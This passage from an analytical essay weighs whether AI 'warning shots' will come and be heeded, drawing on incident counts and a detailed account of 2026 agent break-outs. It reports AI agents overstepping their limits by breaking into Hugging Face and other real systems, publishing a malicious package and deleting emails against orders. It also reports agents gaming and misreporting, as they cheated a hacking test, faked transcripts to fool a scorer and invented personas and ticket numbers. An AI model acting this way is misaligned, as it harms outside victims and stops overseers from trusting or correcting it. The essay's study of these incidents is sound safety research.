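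News coverage of the study tended to omit its qualifications. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an AI-summarised entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports nearly 700 real-world cases. But the study counts "scheming-related" incidents, which include cases where an AI openly acts against its user's wishes. Of the 698 incidents, 516 got the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about the source. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

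That top-scoring incident is the one that most resembles Sydney. An AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a software library with about 130 million downloads a month. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Bing had only talked about harming people who provoked it, but this agent had the tools to try. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which had not called for anything like the post.

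Other incidents were less dramatic and probably more typical. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Kimi failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Over several months, Grok invented review queues and ticket numbers for a user's suggested edits to xAI's online encyclopedia. The researchers also found more damaging failures, including the deletion of a system that held two and a half years of student work, but they thought incompetence might explain those better than scheming. They found no example of catastrophic scheming.

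In a check on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed well with those of two human experts, and slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 52 posts are far too few to detect an error rate that would matter in this search. If Claude wrongly passed one in every 500 innocent posts, it would produce about 365 false reports, or roughly 40% of the 895.

The rise over time is harder to dismiss. Monthly incidents grew 4.9 times, from 65 to 319, while the posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7 times. If false reports were a fixed share of those posts, they would also have grown 1.7 times. Something else must explain the rest, most likely that people were using many more agents. OpenClaw, a popular free tool for running agents, came out in November 2025, a month after the count began. If people were running five times as many agents by March, the rate of incidents per agent had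 not risen. The study has no figure for the total number of agents or conversations, so it cannot show whether models were becoming more likely to scheme.

X is also an unusual place to look for incidents, because many of its users are programmers and AI enthusiasts who notice odd behaviour and enjoy sharing it. Many professional developers can't post what happens at work, and other people may not recognise a deception. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concluded that the true number of such incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. That is probably right for misbehaviour in general, but it is less certain for scheming, since the people most likely to post a strange screenshot may also be the most inclined to interpret it as scheming.

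METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue, avoids some of these problems. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived somebody. This list also lacks a total to compare the cases with, but 25 well-documented cases are enough to show that agents sometimes do both outside fictional companies.

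As far as anyone knows, governments did little more than log the count in its first weeks. But complaints on X can get a developer to act. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that Replit had to update its coding agent after an earlier incident attracted attention on the platform.

### What the no-warning claim has to give up

Reward hacking is the best evidence against the strong form of the "no warning shots" claim, which says there will be no clear public sign of misalignment before it is too late. The models were commercial products and METR published the transcripts, so anyone could read o3's written acknowledgment that its plan was not what the user wanted. Anyone who expected every capable misaligned AI to behave perfectly until it could win was wrong about these models, which behaved much more like the embezzlers Christiano forecast in 2020.

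A defender of the strong form can reply that a sign that is clear to a specialist is not a warning to anyone else. Most people have never heard of METR. The blackmail test reached the newspapers, but its victim was fictional. Bing frightened real users, but it wasn't clear to them what they were seeing. No event before the 2026 break-outs was both well documented and alarming to large numbers of people who had doubted the risk. A defender who replies this way can still claim that there was no warning *shot*, but must admit that there were plenty of signs.

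These failures do not contradict the weak form, because it concerns only an AI that is able to win. But its defenders have to accept that models tried to deceive people before they could do it well, as critics of the treacherous turn had predicted, and that people have had a chance to study the attempts.

But researchers can only study the attempts somebody noticed. METR also said it could become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI had reported to METR involved the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says outside testers cannot rule out this kind of concealment without deep access to the company's internal systems.

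## Whether the argument was revised, and whether the revision was ad hoc

The dates mostly count against the story that pessimists first said AI would give no warning, then decided, after it had given several, that nobody would act on warnings anyway. That order of events would make the unheeded-warning claim look like an excuse for a failed prediction.

### Who said what, and when

The table shows separately whether each writer expects a clear warning and whether they expect people to act well on it.

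| Date | Who | Will a clear warning come? | Will people act well on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom | Accidents, yes. Nothing from an AI strong enough to win. | No. They conclude that smarter AI is safer. |
| October 2017 | Yudkowsky | No sign that everyone accepts. | No, not until it is essentially over. |
| March 2020 | Kokotajlo | A failed takeover, about 5%. Lesser crimes are more likely. | Lesser crimes leave most sceptics unmoved. |
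| 2020 | Christiano | Yes, many. | Partly. The AI community changes, but the warnings may work little better than pandemics do. |
| 2020 | Hubinger | Not from a deceptive AI, by default. | Not the subject of the post. |
| 2022 | Bensinger | Probably not (12%). | No. The reaction makes things worse. |
| October 2022 | Soares | The argument starts from one. | No. |
| February 2023 | *Bing threatens its users* | | |
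| 2024 | Gwern | Yes, but it looks like a silly bug. | No. |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Maybe, but probably not a clear one. | Not unless they prepare. |
| By October 2025 | Elmore | Possibly. | Only if campaigners have educated the public first. |
| Before July 2026 | An EA Forum post on preparing for warning shots | More likely than early arguments assumed. | It could go either way. |
| July 2026 | *OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face* | | |
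| Summer 2026 | *Warning shots for AI existential risk* | Quite possibly none "which generates an appropriate response". | The same sentence answers both questions. |
| August 2026 | Cotra | One has come, and it may be the last. | Uncertain. Companies could paper over the problem. |

Pessimism about how people would respond to warning shots is as old as the rest of the argument. Bostrom, Kokotajlo and Bensinger were each pessimistic at the same time about whether warnings would come and whether people would respond well to them. Soares argued that governments would waste a warning four months before Bing's chatbot, Sydney, threatened users. None of them can have been trying to explain Sydney away. The bluntest statement of the no-warning claim is Hubinger's, from 2020, that by default "we won't get a warning shot at all", and it was only about deception.

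The story is also wrong about what other people in the field believed. Bensinger complained in 2022 that many effective altruists felt confident a warning would come, and had built their plans on everyone suddenly getting serious when it did. Elmore made the same complaint in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* about the many allies who said "we just have to hope for warning shots". The claim that warnings would be ignored began largely as a reply to these hopeful colleagues.

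COVID-19 seems to have done more than any chatbot to spread the claim that warning shots will be ignored. Kokotajlo published *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* on March 26, 2020, early in the pandemic. In the discussion below it, he predicted that if the virus killed millions, society's incompetence would be obvious to most people, who would then support more money for pandemic preparedness. The virus did kill millions, but Congress dropped the $30 billion for preparedness. By October 2022, Soares was reporting that this sort of evidence had made a variety of people more pessimistic about governments. They had changed their view of governments in response to what governments did, which is a proper reason to revise a belief.

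The story's best support is the EA Forum post in the table. Its author wrote that early arguments often assumed there would be no meaningful warning, and that this assumption looked weaker now that developers replace their models frequently, capabilities are uneven and progress might be slow or stall. The author associated the old view especially with Yudkowsky and Bostrom. That description fits the treacherous turn, but it leaves out Bostrom's driverless truck and Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room, in which people have evidence and draw the wrong conclusion or do nothing. The author also thought a warning was worth preparing for because the response could be good or bad, so the post doesn't replace the no-warning claim with a gloomier one.

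### Changes of mind, of emphasis and of speaker

A movement can seem to change its argument because its members change their minds, because they stress a different part of what they already believed, or because different people start to speak for it.

Few people in this debate have publicly changed their minds, and the clearest cases don't fit the story of an ad hoc revision. In a 2020 discussion, Kokotajlo changed his position after Christiano raised an objection, and promised to think in terms of series of minor incidents from then on. He was persuaded by a good objection, not by anything an AI had done in the meantime.

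*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) describes how the attack on Hugging Face changed its writer's position. The writer, who works for an AI safety organisation, had put the chance of doom at 5–15% and had laughed at the idea that an AI would try to escape during a lab test. They had also trusted politicians and the public to crack down on AI companies once the danger became real. They still think society will probably change course, but they had been counting on five or ten years for that and now take seriously the possibility of having between six months and two years. Another forum post, *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, says its writer used to assume that some warning would wake politicians up, but now doubts it, partly because the information people rely on has got so much worse.

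Both writers started out as optimists who expected a warning to work, so neither switched from claiming there would be no warning to claiming it would be ignored. An example of that switch would be someone who predicted no warning, saw one, and only then began to argue that people would ignore it. Such people may well exist, but none of the writers in the table is a clear example.

Yudkowsky and Soares have changed their emphasis. In *Will there be warning shots?* they compare the present to a group of alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad from an unknown poison and never work out that it is the mercury. They say there are already plenty of warning signs, such as a version of OpenAI's o1 that lied, schemed and tried to overwrite the weights of its successor. Elsewhere in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they warn governments not to wait for "a blaring siren that may never sound",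 and add that the world could act on ordinary warnings immediately. They still claim both that a clear warning may never come and that people may fail to act on the warnings they get, but they now spend more time on the second claim, which is natural now that there is some evidence to discuss.

The people making the argument have changed too. Bostrom, a few people at MIRI and the commenters on their posts wrote most of the early texts. Since July 2026 the public case has also come from Cotra and from organisations with much larger audiences. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, says that people "are beginning to pay attention". *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) argues that little about the attack was new, and that the interesting question is why this incident made an impression when others had not. These would be odd things to write if the whole movement had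 retreated to saying that nobody listens. The argument changed a lot between Hubinger in 2020 and 80,000 Hours in 2026, but that may be because different people were making it.

### What would make the revision ad hoc

A revision is ad hoc if it saves a theory from contrary evidence without adding a new testable prediction. The philosopher of science Karl Popper objected to such revisions because the revised theory rules out less than the original did.

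Astronomy has a standard example of a theory being rescued in a way that was not ad hoc. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Urbain Le Verrier saved Newton's theory of gravity by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. He calculated where that planet had to be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of the spot. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. That guess was wrong, but astronomers could check it by looking for the planet. Saying that Newton's law made an exception for Uranus would have been ad hoc, because it would have given them nothing new to check.

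Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, judged a line of research over many revisions. He considered it progressive as long as its revisions predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if they only explained facts that other people had already found.

To apply this here, we have to distinguish two uses of the unheeded-warning claim. People use it either to forecast that warnings will come and will fail, or as a fallback, to claim only that a warning would fail if one came.

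| What happens | No-warning claim | Unheeded-warning claim, as a forecast | Unheeded-warning claim, as a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear warning before it is too late | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| A warning, but no adequate action in time | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| A warning, then adequate action in time | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

Someone who replaces the no-warning claim with the forecast stops ruling out one outcome and starts ruling out another, so they run about the same risk of being proved wrong. Replacing it with the fallback rules out nothing new, which makes it a retreat by Popper's standard. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* ends with the fallback. It concludes that there may be no warning that produces an appropriate response, which is true whether warnings never come or come and fail.

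The fallback can be justified if it comes with a reason. The no-warning claim did not cover how institutions would behave, so a person could hold it and still believe that governments would act sensibly if they got a warning. Soares's argument and the Lemoine effect both contradict that belief, and the Lemoine effect also implies that people will react less and less as similar failures recur. These are new predictions that do not follow from the no-warning claim.

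Bensinger added a riskier prediction in 2022. A commenter had proposed a narrower kind of warning shot, in which an AI clearly shows deceptive and hostile intent and is capable enough to be frightening. Bensinger would have been much more surprised by such an event than by a merely destructive one, and expected that if it happened at all, it would happen very shortly before AI destroyed or saved the world. Cotra's view that the attack on Hugging Face may be the last clear warning is similarly risky. Several more years of clear warnings, with people still in control, would count heavily against both views.

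Bostrom, Kokotajlo, Bensinger and Soares predicted that warnings would go unheeded before Sydney and the agents of 2026 appeared, so they can't have invented the claim to deal with that evidence. Anyone who took up the claim afterwards without giving a reason may still have done so to deal with it.

Whether a warning is ignored also depends on whose response counts. Under Soares's post, a commenter objected that a warning could work without governments, by leading to more alignment research and making it easier to persuade AI companies to adopt particular safeguards. Another commenter, replying to Elmore, compared AI failures to plane crashes, which are useful mainly because investigators can study in detail what went wrong. The political will to make flying safe already exists. If legislators do nothing after an incident but engineers learn enough from it to prevent the next one, the warning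 has still been heeded. Supporters of the claim should say beforehand whether they mean that legislators will ignore warnings or that everyone will.

### How much a warning should change the forecast

A pessimist who learns that a warning has come ought to change at least one number. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that somebody gives these chances to the four steps from an event to safety, each on the assumption that the steps before it have succeeded:

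- 0.3 that a warning comes while people can still act on it
- 0.5 that doubters recognise it as evidence
- 0.4 that companies and governments act in time
- 0.5 that what they do is adequate

Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of a useful warning. Once a warning occurs, the 0.3 becomes 1 and the other figures stay the same, so the chance of a useful warning rises to 10%. That is still low, but it is more than three times the earlier figure.

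Someone who still says 3% has therefore lowered one of the other figures, whether they noticed or not. If they lowered only the chance of timely action, it must have fallen from 40% to 12%. That can be justified, for example if they have since watched governments mishandle a pandemic or respond feebly to this very warning. But the warning alone is no reason to think governments less likely to act, so if nothing else has happened, lowering that figure just protects the conclusion.

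The warning may also have come too late. If our pessimist thinks there is a 60% chance that people can still act on it, the result falls from 10% to 6%. Cotra's worry about the next six months is of this kind, and it is a legitimate reason to stay pessimistic because it is based on how capable the agents turned out to be.

Overall pessimism can even go up. Suppose the same person had put the chance that advanced AI would be dangerously misaligned at 40%, and thought only a useful warning could then prevent catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe was 97% of 40%, or about 39%. If the incident convinces them that misalignment is 70% likely, the risk is now 90% of 70%, or 63%. They can reasonably be both more hopeful about warnings and more frightened of AI than before. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a similar change, except that shorter timelines also made the writer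 less hopeful about the response.

Bensinger put the chance of a warning shot at 12%, but counted only events that people blame for very large destruction. Neither Bing's threats nor the attack on Hugging Face comes near that, so the 12% does not yet need revising. If such an event did happen, Bensinger's figures would imply a larger correction, and the chance of a useful warning should rise about eightfold, from however low a start.

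### The charge that nothing could prove the pessimists wrong

The best-known version of this charge is in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025). The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and they open by saying that their critics think this work will destroy the world. Both they and the people they criticise therefore have an interest in the answer. They do not discuss warning shots specifically, but their complaint easily extends to arguments about them.

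Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also predicts something about current AI systems, and do not demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everybody, and most conceivable motives for sharing them may not be generous, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

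They also catch their opponents in an inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a list of bad behaviour, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, looks just like what their theory of alien drives predicts. If bad behaviour supports the theory, then its absence must count against the theory at least a little. That follows from the rules of probability. The two effects need not be the same size, since one blackmail attempt can tell us more than a thousand polite answers, but the polite answers can't count for nothing. (Barnett and colleagues deny that the list supports the theory anyway, because blackmail and cheating are very human things to do.)

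Their own position has a similar weakness. They call the theory unfalsifiable, but also say that everyday experience with AI contradicts what it would most naturally predict. Both can be true only if the theory has two versions, one that makes a prediction that has held up poorly and another that its defenders fall back on. The strong and weak forms of the no-warning claim fit that description.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, the commenter S.K. argues that AIs may not bother trying to escape or take over unless they know that they can. This is the treacherous turn again. It explains why we see no plots, but it also makes their absence uninformative. On the EA Forum, under a repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one commenter argued that a chain of logic about future systems is a valid reason to worry even when current systems can't yet show the behaviour, and that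 if researchers do demonstrate it, people dismiss the demonstration as a toy. That complaint is justified, as the reaction to the blackmail tests showed. But the chain of logic depends on its premises, and some of them are about how trained models behave, which we can observe.

Another commenter there denied that Yudkowsky and MIRI deserve credit for foreseeing the misbehaviour of today's models. People who worked on programs trained with rewards knew about reward hacking before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, for example, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. For Lakatos, a theory gets credit for predicting facts that nobody expected, but reward hacking was already in the literature.

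Kokotajlo gave a subtler answer in a separate exchange with Barnett, arguing that a theory is falsifiable only in comparison with a rival. If people are arguing about a dog in a burning room, those who say the fire will kill it make testable predictions against anyone who thinks the fire will go out. But they make none until the end against someone who agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow be fine. Likewise, pessimists who expected powerful AI made risky predictions against people who thought it was impossible, but few against optimists who also expected it. Kokotajlo added that the optimists' view is then equally untestable against the pessimists'.

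A commenter disputed the symmetry, using the Second Coming as an example. Jesus's continued absence can't refute the claim that he will come again, but his return tomorrow would refute the claim that he won't. The same asymmetry makes the pessimists' claim about warnings easier to test. One adequate response would refute the claim that institutions will fail to act, but no amount of inaction can refute the claim that they will act eventually, unless the optimist sets a deadline. Barnett and colleagues set none when they predicted that, as AIs gradually become harder to control, people "will be able to observe problems, iterate, and course-correct".

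The unheeded-warning claim is falsifiable in principle, but testing it depends on what counts as an "adequate" response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* supports an immediate halt to frontier AI development, but allows that effective governance might come through many smaller steps, and leaves open how to tell which steps are useful. If only a halt counts, the claim predicts that governments will not promptly shut down one of the most valuable industries in the world. Barnett and colleagues would presumably predict that too, so although the prediction will probably come true, it can't show which side understands institutions better. A test of that would need to specify a lesser response that optimists expect by a given date and pessimists don't.

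## The agent break-outs of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems and moved around inside them over a weekend. The agents had reached some internal datasets and collected credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company did not know who had sent the agents or which AI model they ran on. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. So the staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines.

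Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while trying to cheat on a test.

### The test and the message board

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness did not lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the attack, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other came from those 198. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

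*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that on July 8 some of the stuck agents worked out how to leave messages for each other in a service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and by July 13 they had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

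Within four hours the agents had a way to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. They could have passed by submitting those flags, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They spent the next few days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

They did this in organised teams. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own chance of passing. Cotra described several cases in an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. One agent asked for two more hours on its own task. A coordinator pressed it to keep its promise, saying the result would help hundreds of others, and the agent went ahead. The agent that had invented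 one type of experiment backed out when its own turn came.

The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents used them, together with previously unknown flaws, to get into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level control over parts of several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out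 the rest on July 13.

In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But according to Cotra, the agents barely considered telling a human, and those that did decided against it.

### What OpenAI had already seen

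There had been a message board before the one in July. On May 12, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and started to reply. By May 26, some agents were reaching the internet without permission, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI's staff traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test, which were using the software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know how significant the messages were, and concedes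 that it should have acted sooner on some early signs.

OpenAI's staff had noticed part of the problem in May, in June and again in early July, and each time the work went on. This fits the claim that warnings will go unheeded, on the scale of a single company. It is also close to what Gwern meant by the normalisation of deviance, because nothing terrible had followed from the earlier incidents. The signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, but by June 27 the responders had a fairly accurate description of what the agents were doing.

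Even the attack did not alert OpenAI. In a separate test, agents running on another unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to take administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. The takeover set off an alarm on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the attackers out and three days after it had disclosed the attack. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, when credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face knew were stolen. The METR and Redwood investigation covered events only up to July 13, so it did not examine the takeover. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI's own discussion of the takeover is minimal.

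### Break-outs elsewhere

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. These were the attacks on real companies that Anthropic first blamed mainly on a configuration error. The earliest happened in April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

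The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database in the course of four runs. It recognised in all four that the company was real, and did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
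- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found the third case somewhat reassuring because it involved the newest model, but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

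The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate of unsanctioned actions when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

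AISI's rate is nearly two thousand times Anthropic's, but the two measure different things. Anthropic counted successful break-ins across many kinds of cybersecurity test. AISI also counted attempts, and it used a very hard challenge for which it had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. No agent had to escape from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, though it misbehaved in other runs where it had not been misled in this way. Neither figure estimates how often agents attack outsiders in ordinary use.

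No rate can be calculated for other cases, because they came to light one at a time. In May and June, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki, which they used to share answers and ways around their restrictions. 80,000 Hours reports that independent researchers revealed this on September 4. Some agents posed as an administrator by registering a username that differed from the real one by a single Cyrillic letter. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) adds that OpenAI seems to have known about the episode for months without disclosing it. A week after the wiki story, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service for distributing software, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. It said that the agents in the RubyGems attack had performed only "benign tasks". Agents have also attacked a gym's booking website and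 an Australian government healthcare site.

### Does the attack count as a warning shot?

OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The definitions still give different answers about whether it was one, but they differ less than they did over Bing's threats in 2023.

| Definition | Does the attack count? |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: more than half of current sceptics change their minds | Unproven. Some prominent sceptics did, but nobody has shown that most did. |
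| Bensinger: people blame AI for very large destruction | No. Nobody died, and Hugging Face recovered. |
| EA Forum: a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk | No. There was no catastrophe. |
| Hubinger: a deployed model causes obvious real-world harm | Partly. The harm was real, but the main culprit was a research model under test. |
| *Preparing for a warning shot*: a public, survivable display of misalignment | Yes. OpenAI itself described the behaviour as misaligned. |
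| AISafety.info's broad sense: any AI-caused event that inspires concern | Yes. |

Hubinger's claim is hard to apply because this incident began as a laboratory test and then reached the outside world. A YouGov poll published on September 14 found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, but we can't tell from a single poll how many of them had been sceptics in June, so it doesn't settle Kokotajlo's claim.

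Patel is the best-documented convert. In an earlier interview, Patel had doubted Greenblatt's concrete scenario for how AI could go badly wrong. Patel reasoned that people could read everything the AIs were thinking, and that a conspiracy would need all the other copies of the model to join in and would collapse as soon as one of them told somebody. It also seemed silly to Patel for AIs to conspire over a test score. Greenblatt already knew of a counterexample at OpenAI but was bound by confidentiality. After the investigation came out, Patel told Cotra that AIs less capable than people had "got away with a conspiracy for three months", and promised to "officially eat crow".

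Patel is only one person, but his reaction is unusually clear evidence of why people dismiss such scenarios. He had thought about AI for years and heard the argument from an expert, yet it sounded far-fetched as a story, even though some of it had already happened. Other people may have rejected similar stories for the same reason, so their past judgements of what is plausible deserve less weight. That doesn't make every frightening scenario likely, since most of them had not already happened.

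Patel argued that the agents stayed silent because nearly all of them were the same model, trained to cooperate and given similar instructions, so they tended to make the same choice. Hubinger argued in 2020 that similar AIs would rebel together for this sort of reason, and how quickly hundreds of agents joined the attack is the best evidence so far for that premise. But the attack is evidence against the premise that a misaligned AI will be patient, because these agents drew a great deal of attention to themselves over a test score, and most of them were gone within days.

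### What the critics dispute

One objection is that OpenAI had removed the safeguards that normally restrain its models. OpenAI later found that its ChatGPT setup made the model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, it found, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had turned on such monitoring for these tests. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* asked why OpenAI had not disconnected the test machines from the internet. In principle it had, but the service that supplied the agents with software was still connected.

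The attack is therefore a poor guide to what a customer's chatbot would do, but a better one to what happens inside AI companies, where the newest and least understood models run without safeguards so researchers can measure their capabilities. Lowered hacking filters also can't explain the first message board, which grew out of training tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet. Cotra told Patel that the investigators found no particular evidence that the test's hacking theme made the agents behave worse; the impossible tasks seemed to matter much more.

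Other critics object to the language. Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, quoted a passage from Patel's podcast about "secret AI civilizations" and highlighted its most inflammatory words. When one agent found the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!", and the writer Venkatesh Rao pointed out that such language does not prove the agent felt excited. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

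Critics are right that nothing in the records suggests the agents hated people or planned to rule them, but an AI can be misaligned without feeling anything. Most of what the agents did served the goal of passing a test. Cotra argues that it still makes sense to talk about the agents' goals, because developers train models on human writing and then reward them for reaching goals by whatever methods work.

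Describing the agents as "just doing their task" can be as misleading as calling them "rogue". Some agents hurt their own chances of success to help the others, or collected access and credentials because these might later be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task. This behavior has fairly ordinary explanations, since OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate and many of the volunteers believed they had already failed and so had little to lose. But an agent that adopts the goals of whichever agents it meets is harder to predict than one that only tries to get a good score.

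Alarming stories can also benefit an AI company that is raising money. A model that can outwit a well-defended company sounds valuable, and OpenAI's warning that other developers' models will soon be as capable makes the problem look less specific to OpenAI. Readers have good reason to distrust OpenAI's adjectives, but the attack itself is harder to doubt, because Hugging Face reported it first, without knowing whom to blame, and OpenAI admitted several embarrassing mistakes in its account.

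The independent investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators acknowledge that wanting to encourage future disclosures affected some of their decisions about the report.

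### The last clear warning?

Cotra told Patel that "this might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" for loss of control. The agents were capable enough to mount a sophisticated attack but made almost no effort to hide it from people. Cotra does not expect that combination to last. Companies may start to train agents on human judgements of their work, which would teach the agents to pay attention to what people notice. Later models may also stop reasoning in readable English, and investigators would then have to use one AI to interpret another's reasoning.

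The agents' attempts to alter their own records show how this could happen. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such fakes. The fakes the investigators found were small and fairly obvious tests. In every case they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and did not alter their written reasoning. But the same method would mislead a human reader, and Cotra thinks the agents could easily have aimed it at people if the ExploitGym paper had mentioned human checks. The investigators discovered the tampering on their second-to-last day.

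Luck also helped make the attack public. Outsiders learned of it because the agents left OpenAI's network and broke into a company that noticed and disclosed it. The victims in Anthropic's cases did not notice, and the wiki edits stayed out of the news for about three months. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI, the public might have heard nothing. The attack was public, severe and clearly misaligned, so it is evidence against the strong form of the no-warning claim. It is also evidence that a similar event could easily have gone unnoticed.

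Cotra's argument revives part of the no-warning claim. Kokotajlo thought that few AIs would be strong enough to frighten people but too weak to win. In Cotra's version, most AIs strong enough to frighten people will be careful enough to hide. This is easier to defend because it allows for the warning that has already come and rests on things people can check, such as whether models still reason in English and whether companies let outsiders in after an incident. It also suggests a remedy, since better monitoring and compulsory disclosure would make another clear warning more likely. The original argument offered no remedy because it relied on an AI too clever to catch.

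The weakest step in the argument is from agents that try to deceive people to agents that succeed. In AISI's incident, less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the agent did pay attention to people. It researched them, lied to them and cleaned up after itself, but a volunteer maintainer still turned it down. Like Christiano's embezzlers, Mythos 5 was willing to deceive people before it was good at it. If models remain at this stage for long, there will be more warnings as clear as July's. But Cotra expects the stage to be short, and AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

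## What companies and governments did after the break-outs

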